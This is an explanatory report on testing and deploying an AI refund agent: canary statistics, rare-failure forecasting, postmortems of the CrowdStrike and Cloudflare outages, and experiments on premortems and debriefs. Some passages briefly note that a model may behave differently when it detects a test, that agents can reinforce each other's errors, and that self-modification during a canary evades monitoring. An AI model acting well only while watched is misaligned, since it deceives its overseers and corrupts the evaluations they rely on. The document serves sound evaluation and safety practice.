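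Smaller changes take much longer to detect. Suppose the old version makes wrong refunds in 0.3% of conversations and the new one in 0.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test, the team needs about 7,800 conversations in each group. Collecting them takes more than three weeks, and the new version will make about 47 wrong refunds in that time. With a 1% canary, the same test would take almost four months, and the new version would make just as many wrong refunds. A smaller canary limits the damage from a severe fault while people react to it, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to detect a subtle one.

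### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Few teams will wait three weeks before looking at the results, but each extra look increases the chance of a false alarm. Even when two versions are equally good, the measured difference between them varies by chance, and a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. With ten evenly spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

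Sequential tests allow for repeated checks of the data. After each batch, the test that Zhao and colleagues use calculates how many times more probable the results would be if the versions differed than if they were the same, averaged over a range of possible differences. If the versions are the same, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the team checks. The test therefore requires stronger evidence than a single planned test, which counts a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors (a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance). Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the threshold is at least three standard errors.

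Clustering is a problem here too, because one person may open the app many times. When Zhao and colleagues tested hourly for a week and treated every session as independent, the sequential test raised too many false alarms. They corrected this by dividing users at random into ten groups, leaving out each group in turn and measuring how much the result changed. This brought the false alarm rate below 5%. The refund team could do the same, but it should keep all of a shop's conversations in one group.

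They then tried the whole system on a week of real Uber data. When they artificially changed the metric by about 5% in one group, the system detected the change in at least 97% of runs, after 44 to 58 hours on average. When they changed nothing, it raised a false alarm in at most 1.5% of runs. The metric tracked an event that occurred in about 70% of sessions. Wrong refunds are far rarer, so the refund team could not expect results this quickly.

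### Setting a stop rule

Before the pilot, a team can calculate how often a stop rule would fail an agent that meets the requirement or pass one that doesn't. For example, the log's entry on repeated claims fails if clerks find more than two refunds in 200 conversations. An agent that exactly met the required 99% refusal rate would fail 32% of the time, and one that gave refunds twice as often as allowed would pass 24% of the time.

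A larger sample would be better. If the clerks checked 1,000 conversations and the limit were 15 refunds, the acceptable agent would fail about 5% of the time and the worse one would pass about 15% of the time. The team can use a lower limit if missing a fault would be much worse than pausing unnecessarily. A single case of a sufficiently severe failure, such as a leak of customers' bank details, should stop the pilot.

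Zhao and colleagues also derive a rule from the total loss that a company will tolerate, for example that no more than 1,000 users fail to book a trip because of the new feature. Before each stage, the system calculates how many users it can add while keeping the probability of a greater loss below 10%. When the rule was tested on the real data with an artificial fault, losses exceeded the limit in 12% of runs. A slow fixed timetable did equally well, while a faster one exceeded the limit in 22% of runs. The calculated schedule released harmless features in 52 hours on average, compared with 67 for the slow timetable. Zhao and colleagues recommend that companies start with a fixed timetable because it is easier to implement and understand, which also seems sensible for a small AI team.

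When a pilot ends without a clear answer, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends keeping the old version but recording the result as inconclusive rather than as a failure. The team should collect more data only if it planned to in advance or uses a sequential test. Otherwise it could keep extending the pilot until chance produced the result it wanted. Trying many versions creates a similar problem, since a bad one may eventually pass by luck. The paper therefore proposes stricter standards for each successive version, so that the total risk of a false acceptance stays below 5%. It also says that an agent must not modify itself during a canary, because the team would then be monitoring a different version from the one it had tested.

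Canaries can do harm when the old version is getting worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* studies models that make predictions from data whose patterns change over time. A retrained model first receives 20% of the cases and then all of them. The system restores the old model if the new one is less accurate by a set margin, if the incoming data look corrupted, or if the new model does worse than always guessing the most common answer. According to the paper, repeated checks against the margin cause extra false rollbacks.

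The system also has to wait for the correct answers, which arrived 800 cases late in the main experiments. The two canary stages added 3,700 cases to the wait for each update. Removing the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 data streams the researchers tested, which included electricity and airline records. Their scoring treated all mistakes as equally bad and counted each retraining as one mistake, so waiting hurt the score more than a bad update did. The result is therefore weak evidence about an agent that could empty a shop's account, but it does show that a team should ask how much harm the old version will do during the canary.

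### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some companies' models answer billions of queries a day, so even a fault too rare to appear in a large pilot would occur often. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks from much smaller tests.

Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query will produce bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the model behaved badly. A query that produces bad behaviour once in 100 attempts will usually pass an ordinary test, but it is a warning that a slightly different query could do so more often.

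Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. They give each query a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is its probability of producing the behaviour, so riskier queries score higher. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory allows only three shapes for the extreme end of a distribution. They assume the one in which the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten queries' scores and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

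Suppose the refund team tests its agent offline with fake payments. The riskiest message in 100 produces a wrong refund once in 1,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 100 attempts. If p is the probability of a wrong refund, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in messages, the riskiest message in 100,000 will produce a wrong refund about 13% of the time. The team would get this estimate without exposing any customers to the agent, although it would have to run each message hundreds or thousands of times.

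Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

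Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous, because many small risks add up.

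This is useful evidence that small tests contain more information than a count of failures. But most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own models. They did not check the forecasts against real deployments with millions or billions of queries, and they drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Their simulated attackers, unlike real ones, did not learn from the model's refusals.

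### What more trials of the same kind cannot reveal

The rule of three and these forecasts both assume that full rollout will resemble the test on a larger scale. Suppose 2% of conversations at full rollout are of a kind that never occurred in the pilot, and the agent fails in all of them. It will then make 4,000 mistakes a month, and a million pilot conversations without a mistake would not have ruled this out.

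The people in a pilot often differ from those who come later. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a feature in a couple of cities and then releases it in every city. Shops that volunteer for the refund pilot may have clearer policies and more patient customers than the rest. The team could include shops with complicated policies or customers who write in other languages, and look at their results separately. The rule of three applies to each group, so after 50 clean conversations in Spanish, the failure rate in Spanish could still be as high as 6%.

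A pilot must run longer to detect harm that develops slowly, and adding users can't make up for a shorter run. Observing 1,000 customers for one month gives as many customer-months as observing 100 customers for ten months, but only the longer pilot could show that shop staff gradually stop checking refunds, or that customers leave after six months of poor service. If the company can't wait that long, it can keep a randomly chosen group of shops on the old system after rollout and compare them with the other shops later.

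Attackers may have little reason to target a small pilot. A trick that gets $30 out of the agent is worth more when it works at thousands of shops, and whoever discovers it can share it. The failure rate could then jump in a day from almost zero to something much higher. The team would learn more from paying skilled testers to attack the agent before rollout than from another 10,000 ordinary conversations.

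Some effects appear only when many people use a system. The payment provider may process the pilot's refunds easily but time out under full traffic, and the agent repeats its requests when that happens. Customers may also start using their own agents to request refunds. Reid and colleagues point out that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, because they can pass on and reinforce one another's errors. The team can simulate heavy traffic and groups of agents, but it will have to choose which interactions to simulate.

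Counting failures is also a poor way to learn about irreversible actions, because even one mistake may be unacceptable, and the damage is done by the time the pilot reveals it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying such actions beforehand, controlling them more strictly, and testing the recovery procedure. Recovery can fail even when an action is reversible in principle. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a robot's new software began to misbehave after activation.

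Close supervision can hide an agent's faults, because clerks correct its mistakes before they reach customers. If clerks catch 90% of wrong refunds and three still reach customers, the agent probably made about 30. The team should count every correction as an agent failure and estimate the failure rate both with and without the clerks.

The measurement may also be biased. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reports simulations in which an automated evaluator chose between good and harmful updates. When the evaluator scored every update too high, at least one harmful update passed in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, both with 5,000 trials of each update and with 80,000. Correcting the scores against a more trustworthy method, on a separate sample, kept out all the harmful updates, but with 5,000 trials it also rejected about a third of the good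 ones. These simulations were purely statistical, but the refund team could have the same problem if it used a language model to judge its agent's conversations.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A live pilot is closer to real use than an offline evaluation, but test accounts, unusual limits or an approval step could still reveal that people are watching. If the model behaves well only under those conditions, a larger pilot under the same conditions will be just as misleading. The team can remove these clues one at a time and check whether the model's behaviour changes, but there may be clues it hasn't thought of.

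## How postmortems work, and the records of aviation, medicine and software

Some faults will go undetected in a pilot, and others will cause damage during it. The team then has to work out which of its assumptions was wrong and correct its log. A postmortem gives the team a fixed order of steps for doing this.

### From trigger to action items

A team should choose its postmortem triggers before anything fails, because people who have just had an embarrassing failure can usually find a reason not to write it up. Google's triggers include rollbacks, faults that monitoring missed, any loss of data, downtime above a set threshold, and incidents that take too long to resolve. Anyone with a stake in the service can also request a postmortem. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* has a simpler test, which is whether the outcome surprised people. This test suits a team with an assumptions log, because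 people who are surprised must have assumed something false.

The people involved then write a timeline together, including what they saw and believed at each point. At Etsy, according to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, engineers describe what they did, what effects it had, and what they had expected and assumed. Doing this quickly helps, because experiments on hindsight have found that people who know how an incident ended tend to think they could have seen it coming. The timeline also shows how long the failure lasted before anyone noticed, and who noticed. If a customer noticed first, the organisation also needs to fix its monitoring.

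Most failures have several contributing causes. O'Reilly's *Example Postmortem*, a sample from Google's book, describes an imaginary search engine for Shakespeare's works that goes down for 66 minutes after someone discovers a new sonnet. The program leaked resources whenever a search found nothing. Such searches were usually too rare to matter, but the sonnet contained a word that appeared nowhere else in Shakespeare, and everyone searched for it. An engineer who blamed only the traffic might have bought more servers without fixing the leak.

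Google's example postmortem also has a heading for where the team got lucky. If a failure did little damage only because it happened at a quiet hour, the team still has no safeguard against the same failure at a busy one.

Finally, every action needs an owner and a deadline. Engineers at Google warn that a team that leaves its actions unfinished is accepting a repeat of the outage, and that the repeat will be larger if the service is successful. The company's senior engineers review each draft, checking among other things whether the analysis of causes is deep enough and the fixes have the right priority.

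### A postmortem for the refund agent

Here is a short postmortem for another invented failure of the refund agent, two weeks after the team wrote the log shown earlier.

| Part | What the team wrote |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A shop owner reported wrong refunds that our monitoring had missed. |
| Impact | 38 wrong refunds at one shop, $874 in total. We repaid the shop. |
| Timeline | Friday 12 June, 17:40: the shop starts a clearance sale and adds "no refunds on clearance items" to its website. 18:05: the agent makes the first wrong refund. Saturday, 09:15: a clerk checking a $45 request sees that it is for a clearance item, rejects it and goes on to the next request. Monday, 08:50: the owner phones. 09:05: the account manager stops refunds at the shop. 11:30: refunds resume under the correct policy. |
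| Detection | The owner noticed, almost 63 hours after the first wrong refund. Our daily comparison with the payment provider's records found nothing, because the provider had paid each refund exactly once. |
| Contributing causes | We updated the agent's copy of each policy only on Mondays. Our log listed a sale as a signpost, but nobody watched for sales at weekends. The clerk had no quick way to raise an alarm. No clerk saw the 38 refunds, because each was for $30 or less. |
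| Luck | The shop is small. Two of our largest shops have sales planned for next weekend. |
| Actions | Search for the same fault at other shops (payments engineer, 16 June). Give clerks a button that alerts the engineer on duty (support team leader, 18 June). Compare each shop's website with the agent's copy every hour and stop refunds where they differ (lead developer, 19 June). |
| Change to the assumptions log | Strike out "The agent has each shop's current refund policy." Add "The agent's copy of a shop's policy is never more than an hour out of date." Evidence: none yet. False if: a weekly check of 20 shops finds an older copy. Signpost: the hourly comparison can't read a shop's website. Owner: lead developer. Review: 3 July. If false: stop refunds at that shop. |

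The first draft had a fourth action, to remind the account manager to look out for sales. The team dropped it because the account manager had left for the weekend ten minutes before the sale began, so a reminder would not have helped.

The failure also weakens the safety case, because one small shop accounted for 44% of the $2,000 monthly limit in a single weekend. If the clerk had raised an alarm on Saturday morning, the firm could have stopped the refunds two days earlier.

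### Why people report their mistakes

The clerk lacked a button, but people who can easily report a problem may still keep quiet because they fear punishment. Aviation has worked on this for decades. ICAO's *Annex 13*, part of the Chicago Convention on civil aviation, states that accident investigations are for prevention and requires countries to keep them separate from any proceedings to assign blame. It also restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes, unless an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. Prosecutors can still bring a case, so pilots who talk to investigators are only partly protected.

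Accident investigations start after people have been hurt, so the United States also needed a way to learn about near misses. In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but about six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

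The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. Staff at its Aviation Safety Reporting System remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the database. The FAA may not use the reports to penalise anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

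Pilots who report also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will not fine or suspend a pilot who sent NASA a report within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must not have broken the rules in the previous five years. This immunity gives pilots a selfish reason to report promptly, which seems more dependable than appealing to their sense of duty.

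Software companies have no such law behind them, so engineers have to trust their managers. John Allspaw, an engineering leader at Etsy who later became its chief technology officer, explained the company's approach in a 2012 post that he republished on his site, Kitchen Soap (2013). He considered failure inevitable in complex systems. He argued that if a company punishes an engineer for a mistake, the others will stop describing what they really do. Managers then know less about the work, hidden faults last longer, and more mistakes follow. Allspaw later admitted that the post contained little practical advice, and Etsy (2016) published a guide for people who lead postmortem meetings.

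Some companies go further and reward people who admit mistakes. Etsy's engineers emailed the whole company to explain a mistake so that others would not repeat it. At a Google company meeting, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes despite thorough testing. He had rolled it back at once. Colleagues gave him two bonuses, and thousands of employees, including the founders, applauded. Rewarding the quick rollback makes sense because an engineer who feared for his job might have spent those minutes trying to hide the problem.

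### The objection that nobody is responsible

One objection to blameless postmortems is that they excuse negligence. Google's guidance assumes that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, but an engineer may have skipped a test to leave early. A shop that lost money as a result may reasonably want someone held accountable.

Defenders reply with the idea of a just culture. Etsy, quoted in the blog post *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*, says it tries to balance safety and accountability. It expects to become safer by examining the situation and how people made their decisions than by simply punishing them. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this forward-looking accountability. The engineer who caused a failure still owes colleagues a full account and help with the repair.

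A just culture also needs a limit to its protection. David Marx, who helped bring the idea into American hospitals, recommended consoling people who make honest slips, coaching those with risky habits they have come to think are safe, and punishing only recklessness. The psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether an equally qualified colleague might have done the same in that situation. By that test, the account manager who went home that Friday evening would be protected, because most would have done the same. An engineer who switched off the refund cap to impress a customer and then deleted the records would get no protection.

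This answers the objection for most mistakes, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a mistake was reckless. A manager who has just learned that a slip cost $80,000 will be more inclined to call it reckless than if it had cost $80. The company should therefore write its criteria beforehand and have someone other than the engineer's manager apply them.

A stronger version of the objection concerns executives. Writing that "the system failed" can hide an executive's refusal to pay for weekend cover. The people writing a postmortem can record that decision and the reasons for it without anyone being punished, but they may be afraid to if the executive also sets their pay. A company's no-blame rules also don't remove any legal duty to report a failure.

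### What sets off outages

Once people report honestly and in the same format, a company can count how often its failures share a trigger. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new settings triggered 31%. Changes in users' behaviour came third with 9%, and faulty hardware triggered only 2%.

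So about two thirds of these outages began when Google changed something itself. If canaries could have confined half of those to a small share of users, Google would have had a third fewer widespread outages. The benefit could be larger or smaller, because the tally doesn't separate changes that went through a canary from those that didn't. When a canary stopped a fault early enough, Google would often have written no postmortem, so the tally probably undercounts the successes of canaries.

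The figures also don't measure how risky each change was. Google may have made so many changes that only a tiny fraction caused trouble. A company that stopped changing its software would have other problems, such as unfixed security holes.

Google classified the underlying causes separately. Software faults accounted for 41%, development process failures for 20%, and poor deployment planning for less than 7%. A canary limits the number of people a fault reaches, but someone still has to find out how the fault got in. A canary also does little about the 9% of outages that began with users. If many customers started disguising one kind of claim as another, for example, the refund agent could cause losses in a week when the team had released nothing.

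### CrowdStrike, July 2024

Two well-documented outages began with changes that their makers thought of as data or settings. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

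The update contained patterns for recognising a type of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of these patterns, which listed 21 values to compare, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because every earlier pattern, including those in the tests, accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never looked for it. One of the new patterns required a specific 21st value, so the program tried to read it from a list of 20, and Windows crashed.

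The failed assumption was that the program would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike's automatic checker relied on the same assumption and approved the update. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company trusted the update because of tests in March, the automatic checker, and the success of earlier updates of this kind. None of the four earlier updates had tested the 21st value, so more successes like them would not have been better evidence.

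CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Pattern updates had neither safeguard, probably because the company used them to respond quickly to new attacks. A canary release would very probably have caught this fault, because computers with the update crashed the next time Windows sent the program the relevant kind of message.

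CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it. The withdrawal didn't restart computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back online.

CrowdStrike's analysis covers the code well but staging in much less detail. On the day of the crash, engineers wrote a check on the number of values, which they put into use eight days later, and the company gave dates for several other repairs. The finding on staging is a single sentence, that each such update "should be deployed in a staged rollout". It recommends a change but doesn't explain why the company had previously decided otherwise.

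*One Year Later* (2025), CrowdStrike's own account of its repairs, reports that pattern updates now go out to successive groups of computers and that customers can keep their machines on a particular version. It also reports that the program can detect repeated crashes and put the computer into a safe mode automatically.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries roughly a fifth of global web traffic, according to Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026). It uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. A data file lists the features of a request that the model should consider. Cloudflare's systems generated this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so that the model could keep up with attackers.

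On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The query that built the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying a database. Before the change, it returned one set of columns. Afterwards, it also returned duplicates from a second database, and the file grew to more than 200 features. The software that routes traffic had set aside memory for 200, which seemed generous when only about 60 were in use, and it crashed instead of rejecting the file.

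In its postmortem, Cloudflare (2025) identifies the failed assumption that the query would return columns from only one database. The crash also depended on a broader assumption that a file Cloudflare generated for itself would always be valid. The company promised to check such files as strictly as user input.

Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, but the file built from it still went to the whole network at once. Every five minutes the network received a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had supplied the data, so it failed, recovered and failed again. This looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected that someone was targeting both.

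An automatic test detected a problem within three minutes of the first errors, but the team took about two hours to focus on the file, and most traffic was flowing again only after three hours. Staging a change therefore gives little protection if an unstaged process immediately spreads its effects, and staging can make the cause harder to find.

Some customers were still on older routing software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away real people. A canary release monitored only for error messages would have missed this. The refund agent's mistakes also produce no error messages.

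Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of its web traffic for about 25 minutes. Engineers were gradually releasing protection against a newly discovered security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the change. Switching the tool off looked harmless, and they did so through a system that changed settings across the whole network within seconds. They had never used this off switch on that type of rule, and it exposed a years-old coding error. Cloudflare (2025) said that the improvements it had planned after the November outage would have helped, but that it hadn't finished them.

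Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to release changes to settings the way the company already released software, first to employees and then to increasing shares of customers. The company promised to finish most of the work by the end of March 2026, and Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that it was complete. Most changes to internal settings now go out in stages, and the system automatically reverses those that cause trouble. If the routing software can't read a new file, it is meant to keep using the old one or let traffic through without bot scores. An AI reviewer also checks all of Cloudflare's code against a set of compulsory rules, one of which bans the shortcut that made the software crash on November's bad file. In April, more than 200 employees practised emergency access to internal tools, because security controls had slowed the repairs.

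Cloudflare says the November fault would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. That is plausible, but outsiders can't yet confirm it from the company's record. In mid-August 2026, Cloudflare's list of postmortems included no later global outage. But the November outage was its worst since 2019, and when failures that large are usually years apart, we would expect nine months without one even if nothing had changed. Smaller faults have continued. Tech Times reported that a certificate error disrupted some websites again on 5 June, two days after Cloudflare had fixed the same kind of error.

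### Whether postmortems make systems safer

Companies that write postmortems are confident that they work. Google credits them with fewer outages but gives no figures, and it wrote in a later chapter that, in its experience, a blameless culture makes systems more reliable. But Google was also improving its canaries, monitoring and testing in the same years. To isolate the effect of postmortems, a company could introduce them in randomly chosen teams first and compare those teams' outages with other teams' outages.

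Aviation has a much longer record, but the effect of postmortems is hard to isolate there too. Barnett and Reig Torres (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Blame-free investigation and confidential reporting spread during that time, but so did more reliable engines, systems that warn pilots of approaching ground, and better simulators. Investigators' findings prompted some of these improvements, which makes the effects even harder to separate.

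NASA's reports can't measure the trend either, because they are voluntary and have no denominator. If reports of a certain runway error double, pilots may be making the error more often or may have become more willing to admit it. The reports are much better for showing that a hazard exists and how it arises. One report about the approach to Dulles, shared with every airline, would have been enough to warn the TWA crew.

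Hospital records give more reason to doubt that postmortems prevent repeat failures. After a patient is seriously harmed, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, which resembles a postmortem. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses, conducted at one American institution over eight years. The most common solutions were training staff, changing procedures and reinforcing existing policies. Several kinds of event, including surgeons leaving objects inside patients, happened again after repeated analyses.

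Safety specialists call an action strong if it works even when people are tired or distracted, such as a connector that won't fit the wrong tube. Training and reminders are weak because they depend on memory. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert et al., 2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from hospitals in Victoria, Australia, and rated 8% as strong and 48% as weak.

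These studies suggest that a thorough investigation often ends in a reminder, but they don't prove that the analyses were useless. Some of the events might have been even more common without them, and a grade for strength describes the type of action, not whether it worked. The refund team nearly settled for reminding its account manager. It could ask whether each proposed action would still work if everyone forgot about the incident, and check after three months that the owner had carried it out.

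## Experiments on premortems, assumption checks and debriefs

Randomised experiments can test questions that hospital records can't settle, such as whether analysing failures prevents them. Psychologists have run such experiments on several techniques similar to the assumptions log and the postmortem, but have rarely measured accidents.

### Premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) explains how to run a premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and works out why. The leader briefs everyone on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, each person writes down every reason they can think of, including ones that would normally seem impolite. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the full list looking for ways to strengthen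 the plan.

At one session, a man who had kept quiet through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that the team's software would take hours to run on the military's laptops. The developers had already built a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Someone on the refund team might have written, "A shop started a sale on a Friday evening, and we didn't update its policy until Monday."

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The experiment does not support the word "correctly". As Collins notes in *The premortem*, people who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as merely possible, but the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.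 Someone who would otherwise have thought of ten reasons might think of 13, and the extra three could all be far-fetched.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), whose later experiment Collins also describes, asked 178 university students to assess a plan for handling an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Some did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a critique, or were in a control group. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group.

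Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence with 53 students and a simpler plan, in which a university gave people five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. The premortem lowered confidence more than imagining that the plan had succeeded or doing an unrelated task. The effect size was 0.81 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, but an experiment that small would miss most differences.

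These results are of limited use because lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and nobody carried out the flu plan to see how well it would have worked. A team could also lose confidence in a good plan, or regain it by listing solutions that it never puts into practice.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) looked for side effects in four studies with 2,345 participants in total. Some participants predicted basketball or American football results, and others set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined succeeding. But they also blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and they did no more to improve their results.

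An outside cause can still belong in an assumptions log, as the entries about payment providers do, but there is a risk that the team will look no further than that cause. If someone writes "the provider changed its system", the leader could ask what the team would wish it had done beforehand, as the RAND researchers did when they looked for hedging actions. The participants in these studies were also working alone on personal goals, and may have been more defensive than people discussing a shared plan.

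### Better reasons, and better plans

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), again as reported by Collins, ran the most convincing experiment on the quality of the reasons. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit torpedoes with a fuse that would go off near a target, not only on contact as the existing one did. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used.

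The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both criteria, and they proposed better changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could also check for unlikely but serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams identified more of these too. These results are much closer to what a team needs to know before a pilot. But 101 people in groups of that size make only about 20 teams, so the experiment provides much less evidence than 101 independent results would. All the teams also worked on the same scenario.

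Auditors have had similar results. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa (2009) compared premortems with brainstorming among 111 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors who did premortems came up with more fraud risks, and better ones.

Few researchers have studied what people do after a premortem. In one experiment, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises and evaluated their plans using either a premortem or the standard military method. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer to plan or finish. The experiment was small, but it measured mistakes in carrying out a plan, which are closer to what an AI team cares about than confidence ratings are.

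Software developers may find it harder to act on what they learn. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in total, early in a year-long project. The teams thought of an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, with too many levels or branching storylines, but few teams simplified their games. A refund team could likewise list "the agent has too many powers" as a cause of failure and then launch the agent with all of those powers. Deciding before the premortem who has the authority to remove a feature would help.

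EFCOG, a group of contractors that run American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It reported that premortems were very good at bringing out risks. The review shows that real project teams can keep using the method for years, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these risks the teams would have found without premortems.

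### Assumption checks in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies have a procedure much like the assumptions log, called a key assumptions check. Analysts write down the beliefs that support a judgement and ask how the judgement would change if each one were false. The check is one of the structured analytic techniques that American agencies promoted after failing to prevent the attacks of September 2001 and then overestimating Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress required analysts by law to use such techniques, but a third of the 80 analysts surveyed at one agency said they never used them.

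RAND researchers Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, report a pilot study in which publications that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes and implications than other publications did. In some of the publications that used them, readers could not easily see the key assumptions or the reasoning behind the technique. The study didn't randomly assign the techniques, so the difference may have arisen because more careful analysts used them. Considering a broader range of outcomes also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

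Artner and colleagues pointed out that the agencies had not systematically evaluated the techniques, and recommended controlled experiments under conditions similar to real intelligence work. Critics doubt that the results would be good. Mattis (2016), in *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, argues that checking key assumptions does not improve how analysts interpret information, although he offers this as an opinion rather than a trial result.

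A later trial by Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested a related technique, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against several competing explanations. Analysts who learned and used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who followed no set method. The result shows that a sensible procedure can fail to improve judgement, though it doesn't show that listing assumptions is useless. Controlled trials of the assumptions check on its own are hard to find, so the case for an assumptions log still depends mainly on examples and the reasoning behind it.

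### Debriefs

Debriefs have much stronger experimental support. In a debrief, the people who did a task hold a structured discussion soon afterwards about what happened, why, and what they will do differently. The US Army calls this an after-action review. A debrief resembles a postmortem, except that teams usually hold debriefs whether or not anything went wrong.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs had an average effect size of 0.67, which they describe as an improvement of about 25%. If performance follows a bell curve, this means that the average debriefed team does better than about 75% of the teams that weren't debriefed, instead of 50%. It doesn't mean that debriefed teams make 25% fewer mistakes. The effect was similar for individuals and teams, and in simulated and real settings. Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined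 61 studies and found an effect of 0.79. Both averages could be somewhat too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work.

Most of these experiments measured performance on training tasks that people soon repeated. A medical team that debriefs after a simulated emergency can apply the lesson in another simulation the same afternoon. Lessons from a postmortem on a rare failure are harder to apply, because the next failure may be years away and may have a different cause. The refund team could expect more benefit from a half-hour debrief after each week of the pilot, because clerks will see similar cases again within days.

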